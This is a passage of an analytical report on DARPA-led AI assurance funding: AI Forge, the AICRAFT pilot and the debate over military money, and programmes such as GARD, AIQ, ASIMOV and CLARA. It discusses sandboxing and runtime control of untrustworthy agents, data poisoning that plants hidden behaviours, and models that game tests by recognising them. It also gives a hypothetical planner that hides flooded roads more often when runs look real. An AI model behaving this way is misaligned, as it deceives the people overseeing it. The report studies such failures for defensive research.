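Most of the alignment work is in the control thrust, because DARPA defines control broadly, as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". Under Verifiable Steerability, DARPA describes many AI failures as "failures of intent" and gives two causes. One is goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what people wanted. The convoy planner's developer made this mistake by rewarding plans that officers approved.

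The other is goal misgeneralisation, which DARPA describes as a learned capability that works in training and then fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for a system that stays capable in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The simulated agent that ran past the coin, for example, was still good at obstacle courses. DARPA's wording would also cover a model that only becomes less accurate on unfamiliar data, so a team could win funding under this challenge for ordinary reliability work.

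DARPA's preferred solution is a model that recognises the limits of its competence and stops to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. This would prevent many errors but would help less with a wrong goal, because a planner that had learned to please officers could be sure of its facts and so not ask.

For the sandboxing challenge, DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy because its learned goals differ from those of its operators. The researchers would build an enclosure that limits what the agent can do and where it can send information. Checking every action beforehand would be too slow, so DARPA suggests prior approval for dangerous actions and later or random checks for the rest. For the runtime control challenge, researchers would look for ways to intervene in a working agent by overriding its instructions, altering its internal activity or taking away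 a tool. Both challenges are AI control in the narrower sense, since the resulting methods would be useful even if the agent were misaligned.

All five robustness challenges assume an adversary. In the challenge on training data, DARPA accepts that nobody can guarantee the integrity of text gathered from the whole internet, and notes that a small, fixed number of manipulated files can plant a hidden behaviour. It wants methods that limit the influence of bad data and detect its effects. These methods might also detect hidden behaviours that nobody planted, which would make this challenge the most useful of the five for alignment.

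DARPA holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks. This is a large assumption for an assurance programme, because a model that changes after its acceptance test, whether through enemy action or ordinary experience, is no longer quite the model that passed.

The published selection process does not reserve money for any particular thrust, so the programme could fund only security projects and stay within its terms.

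### What a one-year project might build

Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance deals most directly with models that recognise tests. DARPA says today's benchmarks are static, do not predict how agents will perform in use, and can be gamed by agents that learn they are being tested. DARPA asks for simulated settings that respond to the agent, sudden disruptions, and red teams that look for deception and drifting goals.

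A university team could do this for the convoy planner. It would build a simulated supply network in which the planner's choices affect later convoys. For example, if the planner sends heavy lorries over a weak bridge, the bridge closes and later convoys have to go round. The team would also train several versions of the planner and plant a fault in some of them, such as leaving out flooded roads when an officer is about to review the plan. Because the team knows which versions are faulty, it can check whether its tests find them.

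The team would next run pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail. One might contain obvious signs of a test, such as invented place names, while the other looks like a routine order. Suppose a planner hides a flooded road in 2 of 200 runs that look like tests (1 per cent) and in 18 of 200 that look real (9 per cent). The gap of 8 percentage points measures how much the appearance of a test changes its behaviour. A benchmark of only obvious tests would show a failure rate of just 1 per cent.

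Colleagues who did not know which planners were faulty would then try to identify them with the new tests. The team would count how many faulty planners the colleagues caught and how many sound ones they wrongly flagged. In the last few months, the team would record a predicted failure rate for each planner, then test all the planners in a larger exercise with new roads, weather and staff. The project would succeed if its predictions were closer to the observed rates than predictions from an ordinary benchmark.

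This seems feasible in a year and would be useful to a military buyer. But the final exercise would still be a simulation, and a planner might recognise it as one too. The project could show that a cheap test predicts the results of an expensive one, but not that either predicts behaviour in a war. DARPA also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, which a few hundred runs cannot provide.

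CAISI has an interest in the same problem. NIST lists a post on the centre's research blog about cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

### How a university gets an award

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, describes the steps in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research starts each cycle by sending the call to universities that have joined the programme's forum. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. If a university sends several, reviewers consider only the first that meets the rules. Universities submit the abstract with a letter of support from the university, an estimate of costs and computing needs, and the CVs of key staff.

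Riverside Research passes the abstracts to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to a Pitch Day, where they present their ideas in person or by video, and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each project runs for 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council, which DARPA leads and NSF co-leads, according to Marge's conference slides, *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026).

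The limit of one abstract makes the competition manageable and gives a small college the same number of entries as MIT. It also moves much of the selection inside the universities, where a proposal on hidden goals may have to compete with one on data poisoning from the same department. Academics can partly avoid this by joining another university's bid, which does not use up their own university's entry. National laboratories and federally funded research centres cannot take part. Companies and other outside partners can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves, but cannot lead one. This limits the role of the independent nonprofit groups that do a good deal of alignment research.

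DARPA's request for information mentioned projects from $750,000 to "$3M or higher". The first cycle capped them at $1.5 million each, including overhead, salaries, student support, travel and subcontractors. DARPA expected to make several awards a year, but its launch documents give no total budget. Ten awards at the cap would cost $15 million. The cap is a familiar size for a DARPA university award. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project with New York University on the reliability of language models. The cap is far below the ceilings on the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies.

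Cloud computing and model credits come on top of the $1.5 million. Applicants must estimate and justify what they need, but GovSignals lists no fixed limit per project. This support could be worth as much as the cash to a team that wants to train and test many versions of a model.

The principal investigator and any co-investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents, and the principal investigator must spend at least 20 per cent of their time on the project. Other foreign nationals can work on a project, even as a technical lead, if they get approval before the pitch stage. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file a separate justification and upload two identity documents. American AI laboratories rely heavily on foreign students and researchers, so these rules may discourage some strong teams from applying.

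Universities must share what they produce, preferably under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software without publishing their own changes. They must also disclose any existing intellectual property they bring to the project. DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property.

### No awards yet, and a second list

In late August 2026, the GovSignals platform listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge* described the first cycle as closed. DARPA and its partners had not announced any winners by late November. This may only mean that subcontract negotiations were slow or the agencies had not publicised the results. If the first projects start in January 2027, they will finish about two and a half years after the Action Plan.

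The agencies have since replaced the list of challenges, which DARPA had promised to update every six months. The version for the second cycle, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of fifteen. Robustness now has two challenges instead of five, and a new fourth thrust, AI assurance, also has two. One of these, on scientific results beyond human expertise, was previously under interpretability, where it never fitted well.

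The new list gives alignment a larger share. The control category keeps three challenges: enforcing limits on what an agent may do, checking that it remains steerable when its objectives change, and controlling AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. The last could cover the danger CNAS described, that a model helping to build its successors could pass on its faults. In the first list, automated science appeared mainly as something to evaluate or confine.

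Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance is no longer on the list under that name, though parts of it may survive in two of the new challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time". A team funded for the original challenge in the first cycle would start work after the programme had already rewritten it. The platform's page carried a promise of a schedule for the next round on 23 October, and still did in late November.

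### Will companies use the results?

DARPA wants to "de-risk" hard problems so that frontier companies will invest in them. Its stated hypothesis is that research done before companies start competing over a technology can speed the technology's adoption by industry and government. NSF calls the same idea a principle on its programme page, but "hypothesis" is more accurate because the programme has no results yet.

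A reasonable argument for the programme is that a company may avoid a research problem because it doubts that a solution exists, and a university can remove that doubt by finding one with public money. The licence then lets the company use the code in a commercial product. Companies also advise on which problems to study and assign staff as contacts for the projects. According to Marge, they supply model credits and computing power, and in return get intellectual property, early software and access to talented researchers. Access to researchers may matter most, because a student who spends a year on sandboxes and then joins an AI company brings the methods along.

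Marge argued in DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that some research needs both enormous computing power and deep work on a particular mission, a combination that neither companies nor universities can easily provide alone. This is plausible for testing agents in military settings, because companies have the models and defence agencies know the missions.

DARPA attributes the neglect to the lack of a quick commercial payoff. In the words of Marge's slides, "the market will not solve this organically". Research alone does not remove this obstacle, because it can show that a method works without creating demand for it. Suppose a university develops a good way to detect hidden goals that adds 10 per cent to the cost of training a model. A company might accept that the method works and still not use it, because its customers do not ask for it and its competitors do not pay for it.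 Someone would have to buy the safer model or require the method, and AI Forge does not commit any agency to do either.

Uptake will probably vary widely between challenges. Businesses also want agents that do not leak confidential data, so they are likely to adopt a fast and reliable sandbox without being pushed. Provenance records and runtime controls also have obvious civilian uses. Verifiable steerability may require a company to change how it trains its main model, which is much more to ask. If companies adopt only the tools with obvious civilian uses, AI Forge will have helped them with work they already had reasons to do.

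Access to models is another weak point. DARPA promises universities "frontier-scale compute and models", but the published rules mention only cloud computing and model credits. Credits normally let researchers send a model questions and read its answers. Causal interpretability requires seeing and changing the model's internal activity, which companies rarely allow outsiders to do. Researchers could instead use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI assessed one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 2026. Researchers who did so would have to show that their findings also hold for the closed models that the Pentagon buys.

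DARPA could test its hypothesis fairly easily by asking a company or agency, before each project starts, what result would persuade it to adopt the method, and checking two years later whether it had adopted it. DARPA's published measures of success are new techniques and a lasting partnership with shared tools, standards and benchmarks. The programme could achieve all of these without any company changing how it trains or tests a model.

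### Is a year long enough?

DARPA has a good reason to keep projects short. Marge's slides list Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, followed by new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in February 2026. A three-year study of one model would end long after most people had stopped using it. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) makes no recommendation on how to use machine learning in defence software, partly because the technology was changing too fast for solid advice. Short projects also let a funder drop an idea that is not working.

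Marge contrasts the Pentagon's multi-year procurement with "6-month venture cycles". Each project lasts a year, so the six months must be the gap between calls. The agencies will revise the challenges about twice during each project.

A year suits projects that build something and measure it, such as the convoy simulation or a prototype sandbox, but is much less suitable for finding out why training produces unintended goals. A theory of this could outlast any particular model, which weakens the case for hurrying, and doctoral students normally spend several years on such a question. A university would also have to hire people for posts that might end after 12 months. DARPA's own wording suggests longer work, since it wants sandboxes that are "provably secure-by-construction" and groups of agents that no enemy could manipulate into a catastrophic failure.

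Follow-on awards would solve much of this. DARPA could fund a year of exploration and then give the best teams three more years. The published process has no such stage after the final demonstration. A team with promising results could presumably apply again, but its university would have to choose it as its only entry, and its work would have to fit the challenges listed at that time.

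## The AICRAFT pilot and the argument over taking military money

AICRAFT is a DARPA-funded project much smaller than AI Forge. It offers alignment researchers two weeks, while AI Forge gives research teams a year. AE Studio, whose leaders made the December 2025 proposal, runs AICRAFT and announced it on LessWrong in early 2026. Readers there argued about whether alignment researchers should take military money at all.

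### Six ideas, two weeks each

AICRAFT stands for Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent. DARPA funds it as a "seedling", a small project to explore whether an idea deserves a larger programme. AE Studio asked for 500-word abstracts by 27 March 2026 and planned to choose six researchers in April. University and company employees could take part if they could sign a subcontract with AE Studio.

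Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project, explaining the idea at a planning session, answering messages during the work, and watching a demonstration at the end of each week. AE Studio's engineers would spend at least 60 hours doing the rest, with rented cloud computing and access to frontier models. Each researcher would get $1,000 and a final report. AE Studio would recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension. AE Studio gave no total budget, but the six stipends come to only $6,000, so most of the money presumably pays for its own staff and computing.

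AE Studio hypothesises that most alignment researchers have more ideas than engineering time. They either run their own experiments or manage the people who do, and both limit how many ideas they can try. America has far more machine-learning engineers than alignment specialists. If ordinary engineers can test a specialist's idea with little supervision, the field can do more research without waiting to train more specialists. AE Studio developed this way of working with commercial clients. *Alignment Scientist Engineer*, an AE Studio advert copied on Gravityer's job board, describes putting a technical team around someone with an idea and talking to them once a week.

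For the hypothesis to hold, researchers must have good ideas that they could not otherwise test, and the engineers must be able to test them properly with four hours of guidance. AE Studio could check the engineering by asking each researcher whether the experiment properly tested the idea. To check whether researchers could have tested their ideas without the pilot, it could follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of them tested their ideas within six months anyway, engineering time was not the main obstacle.

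Six trials are too few to measure how often such ideas succeed. If one in ten of the high-risk ideas AE Studio wants were worth pursuing, there would be about a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) that all six failed, even though the programme was worthwhile. If two of the six succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 78 per cent. The pilots could still show that the arrangement is practical, and they could cheaply rule out some bad ideas, which AE Studio counts as a useful result.

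In an earlier AE Studio project on "self-other overlap" training, researchers wrote pairs of short prompts that differed only in whether they concerned the model itself or someone called Bob, then trained models to have similar internal activity for both prompts in a pair. The trained models deceived less often in tests such as one where the model could mislead a burglar about which room to rob. A critic asked whether ordinary fine-tuning would have worked as well, and whether the effect would extend to realistic deception. Mike Vaiana of AE Studio accepted that the team had neither made the comparison nor shown that the effect generalised robustly, but said the work was meant to find out whether the method worked at all and deserved more study. A two-week sprint can sometimes establish that much, but it is too short to show whether a method beats ordinary fine-tuning or extends to realistic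 deception.

AI agents may also be ending the shortage that AICRAFT is meant to relieve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and tried to improve its scores on public safety benchmarks. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that didn't, which is some evidence against AICRAFT's premise that researchers' untested ideas are valuable.

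But this result covers only failures that a benchmark can measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot reliably judge. Many of the ideas AICRAFT wants probably concern these harder problems. People may also still be useful for adding variety to the ideas being pursued. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point because the agents might otherwise all have pursued nearly the same idea.

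### No published results, and a firm with an interest

By late November 2026 neither AE Studio nor DARPA had published the names of the six researchers, their projects or any results, or announced any three-month extension. AE Studio had by then advertised another government-funded programme, also with six researchers and two-week sprints. According to Vaiana's summary, applicants to this programme must address one of six set questions, which AICRAFT did not require. The new programme may be a successor to AICRAFT, and it suggests that some official liked the format, but it is not evidence that the first six ideas worked. It is also a poorer test of the original hypothesis, since researchers with a backlog of their own ideas can bring only those that fit the questions.

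AE Studio, which runs the pilot, also campaigns for more government funding of this kind. It takes its case for alignment to senior officials in Congress, the White House and defence agencies. It told AICRAFT applicants that successful pilots would strengthen the case for much larger government investment, and that the pilot might be their most important research engagement of the year. AE Studio chooses the researchers, does most of the work, writes the reports and recommends which pilots DARPA should extend. This is not improper, but a favourable report from the firm would be weak evidence alone. The evidence would be much stronger if the firm set its criteria beforehand and published all six results, including any failures.

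Some of the claims it made to applicants also needed more support. It called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community, though DARPA had met eight frontier AI companies in January to plan AI Forge. Its source for DARPA's goal of "military-grade AI" was a newspaper article by its own chief executive.

AE Studio's funding also seems to be changing. In September 2025 it described its alignment laboratory as "self-funded and independent". In *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, it said that its consulting business pays for the research "with no strings attached". By November 2026 it was calling the team "independent and grant-funded".

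### The objection and two replies

One LessWrong reader, who strongly opposed war, thought an AI safety forum should not welcome the project, and compared the announcement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The reader regarded armed forces as the worst case of misuse, because they want AI that is dangerous by design. The reader argued that research to make weapons follow their operators more reliably also makes them more usable, and so helps militaries build more dangerous systems. They wanted AI systems to have firm moral principles, such as a commitment to peace and lawful conduct, as well as obedience. They also considered recent American military action in Iran and Venezuela a grave breach of international law, and criticised AE Studio for not mentioning such problems.

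The narrow definition of alignment allows this objection, because a fully aligned system can carry out a terrible order. Some supporters of military alignment funding, such as Mark Beall, also want more destructive power. But a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets can kill civilians whom nobody meant to attack, so even someone who opposes a war has a reason to want that fault fixed.

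Vaiana replied with some sympathy, recalling that he had once refused to take part in an experiment on a living fly's brain because he could not be sure the fly was not suffering. But he pointed out that AICRAFT is basic research (category 6.1) and likened it to work funded by the National Science Foundation. He argued that the objection therefore did not rule out the project unless the reader wanted to halt all basic research on alignment.

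That conclusion is too strong. The reader could support the same research and still want a civilian agency to pay for it. The budget category describes the stage of the work, and a funder can pay for basic science because it expects to use the results later. AE Studio also expects military use. In *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge* it welcomed that programme as a way to get alignment research into military applications, and it told AICRAFT's applicants that the armed forces cannot field systems with hidden objectives. Vaiana is right that a two-week study of training methods is far from a weapon. But AE Studio says the pilot matters mainly because it could lead to much larger government spending, and that spending might well include applied research in categories 6.2 and 6.3.

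Another participant argued that alignment researchers should take part because the Pentagon will build AI with or without them, and if they refuse, it will rely on fewer and less able people and its systems will be worse aligned. On this view, the reader was putting their own moral purity ahead of consequences. The participant also dismissed the demand for moral principles as a wish, arguing that nobody can make a model good by writing "be good" into its training objective.

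The last point is weaker than it sounds. Developers do train models towards principles, and Anthropic's published constitution for Claude is one attempt. Training may not instil principles reliably, but the same is true of obedience to a commander, so this is no more reason to dismiss peaceful values as a mere wish than to dismiss military alignment.

### Would staying away make military AI less safe?

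The strategic argument assumes that if researchers stayed away, the loss of safety in military systems would outweigh any reduction in their use. Suppose the Pentagon has 100 AI systems in sensitive roles, each with a 3 per cent chance per year of a serious failure caused by a wrong goal. That is an average of three failures a year. If alignment researchers reduce the chance to 2 per cent, the average falls to two, provided the number of systems stays the same. But commanders who trust the systems more will probably use more of them. At 150 systems the average is back to three, and above 150 the research has led to more failures.

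Such growth is quite likely, because wider use is one of the main benefits that CNAS and other supporters promise. The calculation also leaves out harm that commanders intend, which worried the anti-war reader most. That harm could grow with the number of systems even if every one were perfectly aligned.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether poor alignment slows the Pentagon's deployment of AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which puts speed first, suggests it may not. If commanders will deploy AI quickly anyway, refusing to help won't slow them, and research that reduces failures is a clear gain.

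But the participant who made the strategic argument also claimed that the Pentagon has a stronger incentive than AI companies to solve alignment, because it cannot deploy systems that pursue hidden objectives. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it will go ahead regardless. If the military could not deploy misaligned systems, withholding the research would delay deployment, as the anti-war reader would presumably want. If it can deploy them, it has less incentive to pay for alignment than the participant thinks.

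Many researchers who refuse defence money would do similar work with other funding, so the argument is also wrong to treat them as lost to the field. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in five months, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. AI Forge would have to fund nearly 27 projects at its $1.5 million cap to spend as much. AE Studio is right that philanthropy cannot match what a government could spend, but a researcher with a good idea in 2025 did not have to rely on the Pentagon for funding.

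The Pentagon and its suppliers can read whatever these researchers publish, so refusing the money keeps little knowledge from the military and does little damage to the safety of its systems. The main exception is research on how models behave in military conditions, which may need classified networks or the help of serving officers. Researchers who refuse the money may also still work for companies that deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ many alignment researchers, and all three signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025.

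The pilot takes four hours of a researcher's time, so joining or declining has almost no direct effect on military AI. Researchers would do better to consider whether they want the larger programme that AE Studio hopes will follow. The case for joining is strongest if that programme would fund research nobody else will fund and let researchers publish it.

### Selection, ownership and publication

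Other participants asked practical questions, and AE Studio answered some of them. One asked who would judge the proposals and what view of alignment the judges held. The Pentagon might want to make today's language models more reliable, to align future superhuman AI programmers that would then build safer systems, or to develop a new kind of AI that is easier to align. A proposal that suits one of these aims could look pointless to a reviewer who has another in mind.

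Vaiana answered that AE Studio would evaluate the proposals, but declined to give detailed criteria because it wanted many different kinds of idea. It preferred ideas with a large potential benefit that neither an employer nor the usual funders would support. It wanted applicants to be able to explain how their idea would change alignment if it worked completely, even if that was unlikely. The lack of detailed criteria suits a search for neglected ideas, but it gives outsiders little basis for checking the choices. The same participant asked about the views of whoever would decide on expanding the programme, and for an example of published work that would have been competitive, but Vaiana's replies addressed neither.

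Someone else asked what researchers could keep, whether AE Studio, the researcher or the US government would own the intellectual property, and what permission a researcher would need before publishing. AE Studio had promised researchers a report with documented results, but a new training algorithm or a carefully chosen dataset is of limited use without the code or data. Vaiana did not answer these questions in the discussion.

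AI Forge's rules are clearer, with a stated preference for open licences. AE Studio also helps the AI Alignment Foundation run a more open programme, advertised in *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026). Fellows work full time for eight weeks, receive $12,000 and aim to publish a LessWrong post, plus a paper if the research supports one. AICRAFT's researchers had no such public commitment to rely on, so they would have had to settle ownership and publication in their subcontracts.

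## CLARA and DARPA's other programmes on AI assurance

DARPA had paid for research into trustworthy AI for almost a decade before it funded AICRAFT, mostly under the names explainability, robustness and assurance. When its staff used the word "alignment", they could mean something different. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation by Turek from July 2021, used "decision-making alignment" to mean how closely a machine's choices in hard cases matched those of selected people. DARPA's most ambitious assurance programme, CLARA, opened for proposals in February 2026. It aims to build AI systems that can prove their conclusions follow from stated rules.

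### Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create systems that users could understand and trust to an appropriate degree. The research teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. Turek reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, though the effort of reading them could make people perform worse.

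One team had volunteers play a version of the video game StarCraft II with an AI helper that they could switch on or off. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that the players understood the helper better and scored higher after seeing explanations of its actions. Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool for finding backdoors that an attacker had planted in image classifiers. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time.

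Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in 2017, dealt with drones, vehicles and other machines with learned components. DARPA wanted safety evidence that engineers could keep up to date while a machine was in service. The main results were methods and software for checking neural networks mathematically. One tool, NNV, calculates every output a network could produce from a given range of inputs. An engineer could use it to show that a steering network will never turn the wheels too sharply for any input in that range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still cites NNV. However, tools of this kind work best on networks far smaller than today's language models.

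DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme dealt with deliberate attacks on AI systems. For example, an attacker can design a sticker that makes an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. Most defences stopped only particular attacks, and DARPA's *GARD* describes a search for defences against whole categories of them. The programme produced free software for building and testing defences, but no general guarantee of robustness. By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the programme's last planned year.

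### SABER, AIQ and ASIMOV

SABER continues GARD's work outside the laboratory. Researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or under controlled conditions, so the security risks of AI on a real battlefield remain "largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*. The programme is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to "discriminative AI", meaning systems that classify or recognise things, such as the camera system that steers a driverless lorry. This excludes language models.

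AIQ, or Artificial Intelligence Quantified, covers language models. DARPA's *AIQ* compares current evaluations to quizzes and says there is no reason to expect the same answers if the questions are reworded. The programme aims to develop mathematics that can use a model's results on some problems to predict how it will do on others. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) describes two 18-month phases. Some teams develop the theory, and others test it on open models such as Llama. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for the testing work.

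For individual problems, AIQ aims to predict test results to within 5 per cent. If a model solves 80 per cent of new problems, the prediction must fall between 76 and 84 per cent. That accuracy would help a buyer choose between models but is too loose for predicting rare disasters. If a model succeeds 96 per cent of the time and the theory predicts 99.9 per cent, the prediction meets the target but puts the failure rate at 0.1 per cent when the true rate is 4 per cent, forty times higher. The programme is also at an early stage. After its first year, Shafto wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks* that evaluation still offered "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

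ASIMOV is meant to find out whether anyone can measure an autonomous weapon's ability to follow ethical norms. Its contractors build simulated scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty and try to quantify a system's performance in them. They don't build weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA's *ASIMOV* calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work, so the programme is closer to CNAS's definition of alignment than SABER or AIQ is.

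DARPA (2024) announced seven ASIMOV contracts, to recipients including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. A contract with CoVar was worth $8 million. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, gives its length as 24 months, so work that began in autumn 2024 was due to end around autumn 2026. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA's programme page still describes the benchmarks as something ASIMOV will produce if it succeeds.

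A newer programme, DICE, was taking proposals in the summer of 2026. It would develop groups of AI agents that carry out long missions "while remaining under control", according to DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*.

### How CLARA works

CLARA stands for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering. It combines two older branches of AI. Machine learning, which includes neural networks, finds patterns in data and handles messy inputs such as photographs and ordinary language, but its results are hard to check. Automated reasoning applies explicit rules to stated facts and can show every step, but somebody has to supply the rules, and the calculations can take too long to be practical.

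*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) illustrates the strengths of rules with a 2015 pilot. Grosof, who now manages CLARA, and colleagues wrote rules for checking bank transactions against a Federal Reserve regulation. The system was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process, its false alarm rate was about 100 times lower, and a compliance officer could read its reasons. The pilot is good evidence for explicit rules in a field where lawyers have already written most of them down, but it doesn't show that rules can be combined with neural networks.

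CLARA's definition of assurance depends on proof, although assurance in general can also come from testing or monitoring. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* quotes the solicitation's definition as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks. Verifiability means that a computer can check whether an answer follows from the rules and facts. Explainability means that an expert in the subject who knows no logic can follow the proof and ideally correct a faulty rule. The proof should be layered, so that a reader can expand one step at a time into no more than about ten smaller steps.

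Companies already attach reasoning tools to language models, for instance by letting a model send arithmetic to a calculator. DARPA's *CLARA* describes this "tack-on" approach as a limited safeguard and calls for reasoning to be part of how the model learns and reaches answers. Grosof's example is a research system called DeepProbLog. In a standard demonstration, a neural network takes images of two handwritten digits and estimates the probability that each is a 0, a 1 and so on. Explicit rules of addition turn those estimates into probabilities for each possible sum. During training, the system compares its answer with the correct sum and passes the error back through the rules to adjust the network.

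CLARA has two technical areas, and no organisation can work in both. Teams in the first develop the theory and open-source software for combining learning with reasoning. Teams in the second build a shared library of data formats, interfaces and explanation tools so that the teams' software works together. Teams may use language models as components, but DARPA does not supply them.

Phase 1 lasts 15 months and covers only how a system draws conclusions. Each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of reasoning. Phase 2 lasts nine months, requires a second kind of machine learning, and also covers training. In both phases the combined system must be fully verifiable, make no more errors than the best existing system, and be more reliable on its chosen task. Its computing time must also be "polynomial", which roughly means that doubling the size of a problem multiplies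 the time by a fixed factor. With exponential growth, adding a single fact can double the time. These requirements are demanding for a two-year programme. An earlier DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, pursued a similar combination, and West Point describes one four-year award under it worth $6.4 million.

A CLARA team can receive up to $2 million over the full 24 months. This limit includes any money the team contributes and up to $60,000 in prizes for winning two competitive hackathons, so a team that wins neither can receive at most $1.94 million. Teams must also pay for computing from their award, according to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). AI Forge's limit is $1.5 million for one year, excluding computing. CLARA's awards are other transaction agreements for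 prototypes, although Grosof classes the work as basic research (6.1).

DARPA (2026) set a target of 16 June 2026 for the awards and expected work to start on 22 June. On that schedule, Phase 1 would finish in September 2027 and Phase 2 in June 2028. DARPA's programme page does not list any winners.

Grosof's slides mention medicine and supply chains as possible uses, but a sample hackathon task runs from recognising a target to choosing a weapon and assigning a second attack.

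### A proof for a convoy route

Suppose the brigade rebuilds its convoy planner in this way. A neural network uses the weather and river levels to estimate the chance that each road will flood. Explicit rules then allow a route only if every bridge can carry the heaviest lorry and every road has an estimated flood risk below 5 per cent. The planner proposes a route with five roads and provides a proof that it meets these rules.

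| Statement | Where it comes from | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The heaviest lorry weighs 32 tonnes and the weakest bridge can carry 40 | Army records | Nothing about whether the records are right |
| Each of the five roads has a 2 per cent flood risk | The neural network | Nothing about whether the estimates are right |
| The route is allowed | The rules, applied to the statements above | That this conclusion follows |
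| An allowed route is safe enough | The people who wrote the rules | Nothing |

The proof is still valuable. This planner has to account for every road, which the original did not, and an officer can see which estimate each conclusion depends on. If a bridge collapses under a lorry, investigators can tell whether the cause was an incorrect record or a faulty rule.

However, the network may be wrong. If it is well calibrated, about 20 of every 1,000 roads that it rates at 2 per cent will flood. If 90 flood, its estimates are too low, even though the proofs are all still valid. A prospective bidder raised this problem, and DARPA replied that it also wanted systems to give information about their probabilities, such as upper and lower limits. The network might then report a risk of between 1 and 8 per cent, and a cautious rule would reject the road because 8 is above 5. That works only if the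 limits are accurate, which someone has to check against real floods.

The rule may be wrong too. Five roads that each have a 2 per cent risk of flooding would all pass, but if they flood independently, the chance that at least one floods is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). A commander who thought the rule kept the flood risk for the whole route below 5 per cent would be mistaken, and the proof would not reveal the error.

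Some of the assumptions that make proofs fast enough to use can also be false. To describe how 600 yes-or-no facts might depend on one another, a system could need 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any computer could store. Grosof's solution is to look for structure. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system needs only about 61,000 numbers. But if the planner treats a main road and its backup as independent, each with a 2 per cent flood risk, it will calculate the risk of losing both as 0.04 per cent. If the same river floods both, the risk is 2 per cent, fifty times higher. DARPA expects teams to develop ways to learn such structure from data, and the learned structure could be wrong too.

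Training a network through rules can introduce a subtler fault. If the digit-adding system saw only pairs made of a 1 and a 4, always with the correct sum of 5, it could learn to read every 1 as a 4 and every 4 as a 1. Its sums on these pairs would be right, and so would its logic, but given two 1s it would answer 8. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and the agent that ran past the coin had learned a similar one. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) cites work on how to reduce such shortcuts.

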